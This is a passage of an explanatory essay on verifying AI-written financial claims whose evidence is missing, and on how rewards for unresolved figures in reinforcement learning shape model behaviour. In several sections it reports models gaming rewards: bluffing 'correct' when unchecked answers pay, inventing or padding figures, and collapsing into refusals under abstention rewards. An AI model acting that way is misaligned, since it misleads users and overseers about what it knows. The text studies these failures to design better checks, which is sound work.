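The conclusion follows if all four premises are true, and sometimes they are nearly true. Suppose someone writes that Kesterfield told investors in October to stop relying on its 2025 accounts. The company would have had to file a Form 8-K, and a checker can read its October and November filings on EDGAR in a few minutes. If none contains the announcement, the claim is almost certainly false.

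The second premise fails for the consensus because the record is in paid databases. The search would probably find nothing whether the consensus was $0.60 or $0.65, so the lack of results doesn't favor either figure.

Philosophers call it an argument from ignorance to conclude that a claim is false because a search found no evidence for it. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* gives the principle usually thought to justify it: "if p were true, then p would be known to be true". Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, treat its strength as a matter of degree, so that some versions are good reasoning and the textbook fallacies are merely weak. The strength depends on how much more likely an empty search is when the claim is false than when it is true.

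*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) accepts a missing entry as grounds for "no" only if the record is complete and covers everything the question asks about. Otherwise the answer is "unknown". For example, an investment manager's Form 13F can't show that the manager had no bet against Kesterfield, because the form omits short positions.

Language models often miss this distinction. Min and colleagues tested three families of models on invented records, conference proceedings and drug labels. The models often treated a partial list as complete when the text only implied that it was partial. Changing the instructions mostly led to fewer wrong "no" answers but more wrong "unknown" answers, or the reverse. A page of search results is a partial list, so a financial checker will face this problem constantly.

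The verifier in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) deliberately answers "refute" when there is no substantive evidence, because the claim carries the burden of proof. In the paper, this verdict means there is no justification for accepting the claim, not that the claim is false. *LLMpedia* (2026) checks encyclopedia articles written by a language model, and its checker must instead answer "insufficient" whenever the evidence does not address a claim. Otherwise, gaps in the evidence would inflate the count of false claims.

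The second policy is better for financial figures because a reader who sees "refuted" beside a consensus of $0.60 will assume the true figure was different.

### "Nothing contradicts it, so accept it"

For the consensus, finding no contradicting evidence doesn't show that the claim is true either, because the database that would contradict $0.60 is the same one that would confirm it. Anyone who infers that a claim is false because nothing confirms it, and also that it is true because nothing contradicts it, has to conclude from the same empty search that it is both.

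How much an unresolved verdict reveals depends on what the checker usually manages to settle. Take 100 claims, of which 80 are true, and a checker that never reaches a wrong verdict but often reaches none. It confirms 60% of the true claims (48) and refutes 50% of the false ones (10). That leaves 32 true claims and 10 false ones unresolved, so the probability that an unresolved claim is true is

0.32 ÷ (0.32 + 0.10) = 0.32 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 76%.

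This is slightly below the original 80% because the checker is a little better at confirming true claims than at refuting false ones. If it settles only 5% of each kind, 76 true claims and 19 false ones remain unsettled, and the probability stays at 80% (76 ÷ 95).

In general, if a share p of claims are true and the checker confirms a share c of the true ones and refutes a share r of the false ones, an unresolved claim is true with probability

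p(1 − c) ÷ [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − r)].

| What the checker can do | True claims confirmed | False claims refuted | Unresolved, out of 100 | Chance that an unresolved claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle about half of each kind | 60% | 50% | 42 | 76% |
| Settle almost nothing, because the records are closed | 5% | 5% | 95 | 80% |
| Only rule out impossible figures | 0% | 60% | 88 | 91% |
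| Read a complete public list | 99% | 0% | 21 | 4% |

The last two rows show when each argument works. A market value is more credible after a check shows that it falls within the day's price range. A complete list of filings confirms nearly every true claim about a filing, and the claims that remain unconfirmed are nearly all false.

The 80% is the weakest part of the calculation because it would have to come from claims that the checker could settle, and a language model may well be less accurate about figures that are hard to find. A checker without a license cannot directly measure how often the model is right about those figures.

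A 76% chance of being true is also not the same as support. A checker that accepted every unresolved claim would let through 10 of the 20 false claims in the first row and 19 of the 20 in the second.

### How two systems label missing evidence

*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system that checks AI-written answers about company filings. It labels each claim supported, contradicted or unverifiable. A claim is unverifiable when no passage matches it closely enough. The system treats this as a failed search that it may be able to fix, so it searches again if necessary and rewrites the claim using what it finds. Guo and colleagues refuse to count such claims as supported because that would confuse a lack of evidence with evidence that agrees with the claim, which they say financial regulation does not allow.

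In a four-week trial, 24 financial analysts put 1,847 queries to the system and noticed 27 errors that it had missed. In 56% of these, the claim depended on a calculation whose inputs were not in the passages the system had retrieved. Under the rule, the system should have marked these claims unverifiable, but it presumably matched them to other passages that looked relevant. In a separate test, it caught only about 71% of 50 wrong figures that were within 5% of the true value.

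FinGround's main score, the "hallucination rate", also combines contradicted and unverifiable claims, although its labels separate them. The score is the percentage of claims with either label. If a model gave Kesterfield's consensus correctly but the filings didn't mention it, the figure would count as a hallucination.

In *DeepResearchEval*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use similar labels to check whole research reports. They collected 100 reports from each of nine AI research systems in 2025. A checking program built on GPT-5-mini searched the web for evidence on each factual statement and marked it Right, Wrong or Unknown. Unknown covers statements with too little evidence and those the program could verify only in part.

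All nine systems had more Unknown statements than Wrong ones. The published score divides the Right statements by all statements, so an Unknown statement lowers a system's score as much as a Wrong one. LongSearchEval (Liu et al.) reports two scores, one that counts unverifiable answers as failures and an "upper score" that counts them as correct. The last column below applies the same idea to three of the nine systems.

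| System | Right, per report | Wrong | Unknown | Published score | Score if every Unknown were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 47.65 | 2.23 | 8.02 | 82.3% | 96.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 66.65 | 4.16 | 16.18 | 76.6% | 95.2% |
| Perplexity | 36.16 | 9.08 | 16.10 | 58.9% | 85.2% |

Manus had the highest published score and Perplexity the lowest, but their ranges overlap. Manus is probably still more accurate, since the checker found about a quarter as many wrong statements from Manus as from Perplexity. The size of its lead depends mostly on statements that nobody confirmed or refuted.

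The checker was too strict in some of the cases it labeled Unknown. One report put the cost of a basic AI system for sorting patients by urgency at $50,000 to $200,000. The checker found a source with exactly that range but labeled the claim Unknown because it wasn't an official standard. None of the four situations applies here, and the verdict should have been Right.

Four experts also labeled 80 statements, and the program agreed with them 73% of the time. That comparison combined Wrong and Unknown into one category, so it doesn't show whether the program can tell a false statement from an unverifiable one.

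### How reliable are human labels?

Researchers usually grade a verifier against labels written by people, but a person can also miss evidence that exists. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked doctoral students to check claims in AI-written research reports on their own specialties. The researchers hid 143 test claims with known answers among the others. The students knew that some claims were tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. Without AI help, they got 60.8% of the test claims right.

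The students' result is worse than it sounds because the researchers had deliberately falsified 120 of the 143 claims, so a student who marked every claim unsupported would have scored 84%. The students made 56 mistakes. Only 23 claims were true, so in at least 33 of those mistakes a student accepted a false claim.

Accuracy rose to 90.9% after three more rounds, in which the students reviewed verdicts and reasons from increasingly capable AI checkers. The checkers probably account for much of the gain, but some of it may come from the extra attention the students gave the same claims each round.

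These percentages don't apply directly to finance. The students worked in fields such as public health and control theory, where one claim can depend on several papers. Finding Kesterfield's earnings in a 10-Q is much easier. The percentages are a better guide to claims that require searching many documents. When a person labels one of those claims "no evidence found", it may mean only that they stopped looking. An answer key should therefore record where the person searched, so that someone else can challenge the label.

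### Too many unresolved verdicts or too many guesses

A checker that leaves 95 of 100 claims unresolved is of little use to an editor with only an hour. Some of those claims may also be left unresolved unnecessarily, as in Pavlíček and colleagues' experiment, where the model already had the evidence. The researchers' automatic rules lowered accuracy by six percentage points on one set of real-world claims. VeriFin's abstentions when it lacks a complete formula also have a drawback.

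Forcing a verdict does more damage, partly because readers can mistake the guesses for findings. *DeepFact* reports that checkers relying on short search extracts often default to "unsupported" when their search fails. One of them, SAFE, recognized only 40.6% of the supported claims.

Guesses can also be right often enough to escape notice. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) replaced the evidence for 300 claims with passages written for other claims. A small model still gave a definite verdict on 43 of the claims. Across the systems tested this way, between 63% and 81% of the definite verdicts were correct. A test that counted only correct verdicts would have given credit for the correct guesses.

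Requiring a quotation helped only a little. A system that had to quote a passage for a second model to review still approved verdicts on 38 of the 300 claims. With a larger reviewing model, the number fell to 25.

Training can make a checker more likely to guess. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) trained one model on examples in which a fixed placeholder always stood in for missing evidence. The model learned to recognize the placeholder perfectly, but when given 54 scientific claims with related but insufficient evidence, it recognized none of them as unresolved. A model trained on related but insufficient passages recognized 69%. The financial equivalent is a page with Kesterfield's second-quarter consensus, which uses the same terms as a claim about the third quarter but doesn't settle it.

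The probabilities can also help with the separate decision of whether to publish an unresolved claim. Suppose looking up a figure in a paid database costs $10 of someone's time. In the first row of the probability table, 24% of unresolved claims are false, so skipping the lookup makes sense only if publishing a wrong figure would cost less than about $42 ($10 ÷ 0.24). If the checker has ruled out impossible figures, as in the third row, only 9% are false and the threshold rises to about $110. A wrong earnings figure could easily cost far more than either amount in a bank's research, but may cost nothing in a private note.

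### What an unresolved verdict should report

A useful unresolved verdict gives the reason, the evidence found so far and the record that would settle the claim. For Kesterfield's consensus, it might read:

> This claim is unresolved because the free sources searched on November 18, 2026 do not give the average forecast for Kesterfield's third-quarter earnings. Bloomberg, FactSet and LSEG each compile their own average, and the claim does not specify which one it uses. Forecasts quoted in news reports before the results range from $0.57 to $0.62, which neither confirms nor rules out an average of $0.60. A subscriber can settle the claim by looking up the average forecast as of November 9, 2026.

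An editor who reads this knows that another web search would probably waste time and that the writer should name the compiler. If the record weren't public yet, the verdict would give the expected publication date instead. If the search had failed, the verdict would list the queries and the pages that didn't open, so the next person could try something else.

The date matters because new evidence can appear later. *OpenFC* (2026), a fact-checking system that searches the open web, instructs its model to use only information available by a cutoff time. It also separates evidence that fails to resolve a claim from evidence that conflicts. If two free websites give different figures for Kesterfield's consensus, the verdict should report both figures.

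## How unresolved figures affect AI training rewards

An editor can read the explanation for an unresolved verdict and decide what to do, but training requires a numeric reward. A developer who trains a language model against a claim verifier therefore has to decide how many points to give an unconfirmed figure, such as a consensus of $0.60. The wrong choice can teach the model to leave out correct figures or to make figures up.

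### From a verdict to a change in the model

Reinforcement learning trains a model on rewards. Most of the studies below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has the model answer the same prompt several times, often eight. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and usually divides by the spread of the group's rewards. Training then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely.

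Suppose someone asks how Kesterfield's third quarter went, and the model writes three answers. All of them correctly give earnings of $0.63 a share. One stops there, one adds the correct consensus forecast of $0.60, and one adds an invented consensus forecast of $0.52. The verifier can read filings but has no database of forecasts, so it marks the earnings figure as supported and both forecasts as unresolved.

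| Answer | Total if unresolved earns −1 | Total if unresolved earns 0 | Total if unresolved earns +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Earnings and the correct consensus | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Earnings and an invented consensus | 0 | 1 | 2 |

A model might produce one answer with the correct consensus forecast, one with an invented consensus forecast, and one with no forecast. If an unresolved claim loses a point, training favors the answer with no forecast. If it gains a point, training favors the two answers with forecasts. If it doesn't affect the score, all three answers score the same and the model learns nothing from them. Under all three rules, the answer with the correct consensus scores no higher than the one with the invented consensus.

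### The expected reward for stating a figure

Let a supported claim earn +1, a refuted claim −1, an unresolved claim u and an omitted figure 0. Let p be the probability that the model's figure is right, and v the probability that the verifier can settle it. A settled figure earns +1 with probability p and −1 with probability 1 − p, or 2p − 1 on average. Stating the figure therefore earns an average of

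v(2p − 1) + (1 − v)u.

Training encourages the model to state the figure if this value is above zero and to omit it if the value is below zero. The next table uses v = 0.2, meaning the verifier settles one claim in five.

| Reward for an unresolved claim | Model is right 90% of the time | Model is right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.64 | −0.96 |
| 0 | +0.16 | −0.16 |
| +1 | +0.96 | +0.64 |

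If an unresolved figure scores −1 (u = −1), a model that is right 90% of the time loses an average of 0.64 points per figure and learns to leave figures out. Even a perfect model would lose 0.6 points per figure, and it would gain only if the verifier could resolve more than half of its figures. If an unresolved figure scores +1 (u = +1), a model that is wrong 90% of the time gains 0.64 points per figure and learns to invent figures.

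When unresolved figures earn no reward (u = 0), stating a figure raises the expected reward only if the model is right more than half the time, which is a sensible rule. But the expected gain or loss shrinks as v, the share of claims the verifier can settle, falls. If the verifier settles one claim in a hundred, a model that is wrong 90% of the time loses an average of only 0.008 points per figure, so a bonus of 0.01 for each extra detail would reward it for inventing figures. A slightly positive u has the same effect. At v = 0.02, setting u to 0.02 rewards the model for stating figures if it is right more than 1% of the time.

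The formula assumes that the verifier settles true and false claims equally often. A verifier that can only rule out impossible figures breaks this assumption. If it refutes 60% of wrong market values and confirms none of the right ones, the expected reward for stating a value is −0.6(1 − p), even at u = 0. A model that is right 90% of the time then loses an average of 0.06 points per value stated, so it learns to omit market values.

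### Experiments that paid for an unchecked answer

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) reports the closest experiments to a positive u. In one task, a model reads a short Python function and calls it buggy or correct. "Buggy" earns r points only if the model also gives an input that makes the function fail, which a program checks. "Correct" earns b points without any check. When the function has a bug, the model can bluff by answering "correct" and earn b, or look for the bug and earn r with probability p. Bluffing earns more on average if b is greater than p × r.

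The models mostly behaved as this comparison predicts. Bottman and Oblomkov tested seven combinations of model and task, including logic puzzles and school mathematics. Honesty never collapsed in a run where p × r was greater than b. In six of the seven combinations, they found a payoff so favorable to bluffing that the models gave the honest answer at most 3% of the time. Ten models whose honesty had collapsed on the logic puzzles still represented the truth internally. A simple classifier using their activations could tell the two kinds of puzzle apart about as well as before the collapse.

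When bluffing earned only slightly more reward, some models recovered, because the checker rewarded only successful attempts and the models got better at making them. To confirm this, a control experiment replaced the checker with random rewards, given to each attempt with probability equal to the model's starting success rate. In nine matched pairs of runs where bluffing earned more, five models stayed honest with the checker and none did with random rewards.

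A verifier without a consensus database resembles the lottery because it gives the same reward to a carefully researched forecast as to an invented one. A model trained with u = +1 would therefore get no extra reward for improving its research. This is a prediction, since none of the experiments involved financial figures.

The mathematics task tested whether penalties for wrong answers push a model to stop answering. A right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost λ points. A model that is right with probability p earns p − λ(1 − p) on average by answering, so one that is right 70.1% of the time should stop once λ passes 0.701 ÷ 0.299, or about 2.3. The model still answered at a penalty of about 2.9 but had stopped at about 9, so the formula predicted the direction correctly and the threshold roughly.

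### RLFKV and financial answers

Researchers at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group trained models specifically on financial answers. Yin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification*, call their method RLFKV. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, splits each answer into units that consist of an entity, a metric, a value and a date. It marks a unit 1 if it agrees with the retrieved documents and 0 if it doesn't. The faithfulness reward is

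e^(−η × min(errors, γ)),

where η determines how fast the reward falls and γ is the largest number of errors that count. An answer without errors earns 1. A very short answer could earn this easily, so an informativeness reward pays 1 if the answer has at least as many units as the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The total is the average of the two rewards.

The researchers trained two small models on 4,000 prompts and tested them on a public set of stock descriptions (FDD) and a broader set from Ant's own business (FDD-ANT). GPT-4o scored each answer 100 if fully correct, 60 if partly correct and 0 if it had serious errors. Each cell below shows the average score, then the average number of units.

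| Model and test | Original model | Both rewards | Faithfulness reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, FDD | 80.0; 11.4 | 83.6; 11.7 | 83.2; 10.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, FDD | 86.5; 13.4 | 89.5; 13.5 | 89.0; 12.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, FDD-ANT | 80.5; 6.5 | 82.1; 8.1 | 81.4; 7.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, FDD-ANT | 90.2; 10.8 | 93.3; 12.3 | 91.9; 11.2 |

Training with both rewards improved accuracy by 1.6 to 3.6 points. With the faithfulness reward alone, the models left out figures on the public test, as one would expect when wrong figures are penalized and right ones aren't rewarded. On Ant's test they gave slightly more figures than before, so the pressure to omit them was fairly weak.

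RLFKV has no "unresolved" verdict, so a figure that the documents don't mention has to count as either consistent or wrong. A checker that looks for support will probably mark it wrong, which resembles setting u = −1.

The informativeness reward could have the opposite effect and encourage the model to invent figures. Suppose the original model gave 12 figures but the documents contain only 11. An accurate answer with 11 figures earns (1 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.5. If the model invents a twelfth, it earns (e^(−η) + 1) ÷ 2, which is more than 0.5 for any η. The results show no sign of this, since scores were slightly higher with the informativeness reward than without it. This may be because the documents usually contained enough figures.

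In Yin and colleagues' analysis, 55% of the remaining errors were missing dates, 28% were wrong dates and 17% were numerical errors, mainly from rounding.

### An all-or-nothing reward

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained models on general questions with a simpler reward. An answer earns 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" therefore earns 1, but so does an answer full of claims that the documents don't mention.

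To save time during training, the researchers collected the evidence in advance. For each prompt, they searched Google using a reference answer and saved up to ten pages. They discarded prompts with fewer than three pages because that is often too little evidence for a reliable check. During training, Qwen3-32B compared each whole answer with the eight most relevant passages. A separate penalty discouraged the model being trained from drifting too far from its original behavior.

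On these questions, the method cut the share of claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers that the evidence didn't support from 61.9% to 37.5%. The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. On short questions, wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. The model now declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of general knowledge, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

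Adding a figure to an otherwise error-free answer changes the expected reward by −v(1 − p), which is never positive. Only the penalty for drifting encourages the model to include figures. When Chen and colleagues weakened that penalty in one experiment, the model wrote short, uninformative answers.

Answers with invented figures are also more likely to pass as v, the chance that the verifier can settle a given figure, falls. Suppose an answer contains ten invented figures, each with a 10% chance of being right. If v is 20% and independent for each figure, the answer passes with probability (1 − 0.2 × 0.9)^10, or about 14%. If v is 1%, it passes about 91% of the time.

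The researchers kept v relatively high by discarding prompts with little evidence. Their results are good evidence about topics the public web covers well, but they don't show how the reward would work for analyst forecasts. The saved pages may also be less useful for checking a wrong answer, because the researchers found them by searching for a reference answer.

#### Counting unresolved claims as wrong or as right

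Chen and colleagues also tried two rewards that treat unresolved claims in opposite ways. One of them, VeriScore, was the share of claims that the documents supported, so an unresolved claim lowered the reward. It reduced unsupported claims in long answers to 40.6%, but the model began to write vague, trivially true statements. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares the quality of answers, fell from 54.7% to 42.2%.

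The other reward was the share of claims that the documents did not contradict, so an unresolved claim counted in the model's favor. Under this reward, the model reportedly padded its answers with correct but less relevant statements, which also lowered its AlpacaEval score. This differs from the invented claims that the formula would suggest. If the model knows enough true but irrelevant statements, it can use them to get the same reward with less risk of contradiction.

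A later reproduction gives reasons for caution about this kind of training. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained five other methods on one base model. None significantly beat the untrained model, apart from a small gain for one method and an apparent gain for another that was an artifact of its one-sentence answers. The researchers also found padding, with 36% of one method's biographies containing claims that were true but irrelevant to the prompt.

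A human audit by Amatya and colleagues suggests that a reward based on VeriScore would penalize some supported claims. Where both annotators agreed, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so about a third of the rejected claims were in fact supported. Amatya and colleagues also checked biographies against the person's Wikipedia article, which supported only two fifths of the claims that a web search had supported. The same claim can therefore earn a reward or a penalty depending on the source used to check it.

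### How Veri-R1 rewards "not enough information"

The verifier can also learn by reinforcement. *Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trained small models this way to search for evidence and label claims as supported, refuted or "not enough information". A correct label earns up to two points. If the claim is supported or refuted, the model earns two points for citing all of the reference evidence, one for citing more than half, and none otherwise. A correct "not enough information" label earns both points without citations, because such claims often have no evidence to cite. The model can earn one more point for precise citations and another for following the required format.

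A model whose search finds nothing gains no label points by guessing "supported", even if the guess is right. If a third of such claims really are unresolved, guessing "not enough information" earns 0.67 points on average. This scoring discourages unfounded verdicts, but it also rewards the model for giving up when its search was poor.

In the experiments, the trained models resolved some claims correctly rather than marking them all unresolved. On FEVER, a collection of short claims about Wikipedia, Qwen2.5-3B gave the right label and evidence for 5.0% of supported claims and 1.7% of refuted ones before training, and for 45.7% and 46.7% afterward. Its accuracy on unresolved claims rose from 50.3% to 55.0%. Results were more uneven on scientific claims, where the model correctly identified 90.3% of the unresolved claims but gave the right label and evidence for only 11.4% of the supported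 ones and 14.8% of the refuted ones.

The reward depends on knowing which claims are unresolved, and whether a claim is unresolved depends on the evidence searched. In the scientific test, "unresolved" means only that a certain set of research abstracts doesn't settle the claim. *OpenFC* searches the open web instead, so it leaves those claims out.

A verifier that returns "unresolved" more often lowers v for any model trained on its verdicts. That can be an improvement if the earlier verdicts were guesses, but it makes the choice of u more important.

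### The missing experiment on unverifiable figures

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on financial figures that its verifier couldn't confirm or refute. There is evidence from code, logic, mathematics and general knowledge that models learn to give confident but unsupported answers when unchecked answers earn high rewards, stop answering when errors are penalized too heavily, and become vague when only supported claims count. It is still a prediction that a model would learn to invent consensus forecasts or omit correct ones.

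The closest experiment to the problem of invented figures uses mathematics problems with a missing premise. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) gives a low reward to a definite number that the model could only have made up. An answer that asks for the missing information gets the highest reward, and one that leaves it as a variable in a formula is also acceptable. A model could similarly give a conditional answer to a financial question, such as "Kesterfield beat expectations if the consensus was below $0.63". But the reward depends on the researchers knowing which problems lack a premise.

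Training data for verifiers can also lack examples of numbers that look checkable but aren't. *OpenFC* used 7,483 claims for reinforcement learning, including 4,689 from a collection of claims about numbers and dates. Only 556 of the 7,483 were labeled "not enough information", and none of those came from the numerical collection. *OpenFC* gave updates from these 556 claims 1.5 times the usual weight, which kept the model learning from them but couldn't replace the missing numerical examples.

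### Stale evidence and copied errors

The formula v(2p − 1) assumes that every verdict is correct. Random mistakes mostly weaken the training signal. If the verifier gives the wrong verdict on a random 10% of settled claims, the average reward becomes 0.8 × v(2p − 1), so right answers still get higher rewards than wrong ones on average. Systematic mistakes are worse because a model can learn to reproduce them.

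Suppose Kesterfield closed at $47.10 on Monday and $48.20 on Tuesday, and the verifier checks answers against a page saved on Monday. A model that correctly reports Tuesday's close loses a point, while one that repeats Monday's gains a point.

In LiveSearch, 66 of 109 answers went out of date in one day. If the verifier's evidence were a day old, current answers would receive +1 on 43 questions and −1 on 66, an average of −0.21, while the previous day's answers would receive +1 on all 109. At v = 0.2 and u = 0, a current figure would receive −0.04 on average and an outdated one +0.20, so training would teach the model to prefer old pages.

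*SearchGym* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in agents trained on old copies of Wikipedia. Training often penalized correct reasoning or rewarded an invented answer that happened to match the answer key, which made training unstable. Training on the live web avoids old copies but requires about 720,000 searches for one pass through 30,000 questions, which would cost more than $500.

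Zhang and colleagues instead built a fictional world of about 3,600 documents and wrote questions answerable from them. Facts in this world never go out of date, so v is close to 1. An agent trained there outperformed one trained on the live web by an average of 10.6% across nine tests. This is a good way to teach searching, but it can't teach a model when a real analyst forecast is reliable.

A copied error has a similar effect. If a data supplier swaps two digits in Kesterfield's earnings and three of five websites copy the error, a verifier that follows the majority will mark $0.36 as supported and the correct $0.63 as refuted. One such mistake matters little, but if the supplier adjusts every company's earnings by its own method, the model can learn to give the adjusted figure whenever someone asks what a company reported.

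More training data from the same verifier won't reveal which accepted answers are wrong. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for a verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. The prompts, answers and rewards look the same whether an accepted answer is right or wrong, so no program that sees only this record can tell the difference. The paper also shows that false accepts can reinforce themselves, because they have more influence on the next update as their share of accepted answers grows.

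### Dated evidence and masking

A partial remedy for stale evidence is to use only pages with a known date. *OpenFC* removes search results that have no date or that appeared after the claim. This prevents later information from affecting a verdict, but older pages remain, so a verifier could still use Monday's price to wrongly refute a claim about Tuesday's. To check a price, it also has to match the evidence to the trading day in the claim.

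Stricter evidence rules make verdicts more reliable but settle fewer claims. Suppose they reduce v, the share of figures settled, from 0.2 to 0.1. If u, the reward for an unresolved figure, is 0, the reward for a model that is right 90% of the time falls from 0.16 to 0.08 but stays positive. If u is −1, it falls from −0.64 to −0.82. Tightening the rules without changing u would therefore increase the pressure to omit correct figures.

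Masking excludes unresolved claims from the reward, which is equivalent to setting u = 0. It suits failed searches. *OpenFC* does something similar when a page times out or a tool breaks, so that training doesn't discourage a reasonable search. When the record is closed, masking protects correct figures but also leaves invented ones almost unpenalized. Any separate bonus for detail, such as the one in RLFKV, can then reward the model for inventing figures.

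A developer could compensate by increasing the penalty for refuted claims. If a refuted claim loses λ points and u = 0, stating a figure has a positive expected reward only if the model is right more than λ ÷ (1 + λ) of the time, whatever the value of v. At λ = 9, the threshold is 90%. But the verifier must then be very accurate too. If it wrongly refuted 10% of correct figures, even a perfect model would average 0.9 − 9 × 0.1 = 0 points per settled claim, so it would gain no reward from stating them.

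### Paying for stated uncertainty

A model could also earn a reward, h, for writing that it couldn't confirm the consensus. With u = 0, stating a figure then pays more only if

p > 1/2 + h ÷ (2v).

At v = 0.2, a reward of h = 0.1 for expressing uncertainty raises the accuracy a model needs to justify stating a figure from 50% to 75%. At h = 0.2, even a perfect model gains nothing by stating the figure rather than expressing uncertainty. The reward for uncertainty therefore has to be smaller than v, and a value that works for company earnings could stop a model from ever giving a forecast.

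*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" could significantly reduce wrong answers without badly hurting performance, especially in larger models. Models have little reason to abstain if they get no reward for it. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) notes that developers train most leading search agents only on whether the final answer matches a reference.

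But rewarding abstention can lead a model to refuse too often. KnowRL, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering scores better on average than declining only when accuracy is above 67%. When they used the published learning rate or skipped a preparatory stage of training, the model collapsed into refusals. *KARL* (2026) explains how this can happen under GRPO. On hard questions, a group of sampled responses often contains only wrong answers and refusals, so any extra reward for refusing makes refusals more likely. Once every response in the group is a refusal, the rewards are identical and learning stops.

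*CalibraRL* (2026) rewards abstaining when the model's other answers to the same question are mostly wrong and penalizes it when they are mostly right. This requires checking which answers are right, which a verifier can't do without the consensus database.

The approach in *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) is easier to adapt. It rewards "No Answer" only when the question has no answer, and gives no content reward for an unnecessary refusal. A financial version could reward stated uncertainty about analyst forecasts but not about earnings in a public 10-Q. The developer would need to know only who holds each kind of record, not the figures. The model would learn to admit when it couldn't confirm a forecast, but it wouldn't learn which forecasts were right.

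### Licensed checks on a sample

A few lookups in a paid database can provide the missing information. Suppose the developer checks a random share a of the claims that the free verifier leaves unresolved, and keeps u = 0 for the rest. The chance of settling a claim rises from v to v + (1 − v)a, or from 0.2 to 0.28 when a = 0.1. The improvement matters most when v is near zero, because inventing figures would otherwise carry almost no expected penalty. With v = 0 and a = 0.1, a model that is wrong 90% of the time would lose an average of 0.08 points per figure.

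The developer can strengthen this signal by multiplying the reward for each sampled claim by 1 ÷ a. The average reward becomes

v(2p − 1) + (1 − v) × a × (1 ÷ a) × (2p − 1) = 2p − 1,

the same as if the verifier could settle every claim. The price is noise, because one sampled figure now counts ten times as much as an ordinary one. Standard GRPO would also partly undo the weighting when it divides by the spread of rewards, so the developer should leave out that step.

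It makes sense to sample prompts rather than individual answers. With 4,000 prompts and eight answers to each, as in RLFKV, five unresolved figures per answer would come to 160,000 figures. But if the eight answers to a prompt discuss the same five figures, a reviewer needs to look up each figure only once to check it in all eight answers. Checking 10% of the prompts would then take about 2,000 lookups, or $20,000 if each cost $10 in labor.

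The sample should also include supported claims, because copied errors never appear among the unresolved claims. Moya and colleagues used checks of this kind to design a correction that makes false accepts less likely and correct answers more likely. The correction works only if it outweighs the verifier's ordinary reward. In their language model experiment, accuracy fell during normal training even as the reward rose, and the correction reversed the decline. For company accounts, these checks are free on EDGAR.

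The developer also has to check the licence for forecasts and exchange data, because terms like Nasdaq's extend to trained models. A model rewarded for answering $0.60 and penalized for answering $0.52 may eventually memorize the licensed figure, even though the reward doesn't show it directly.
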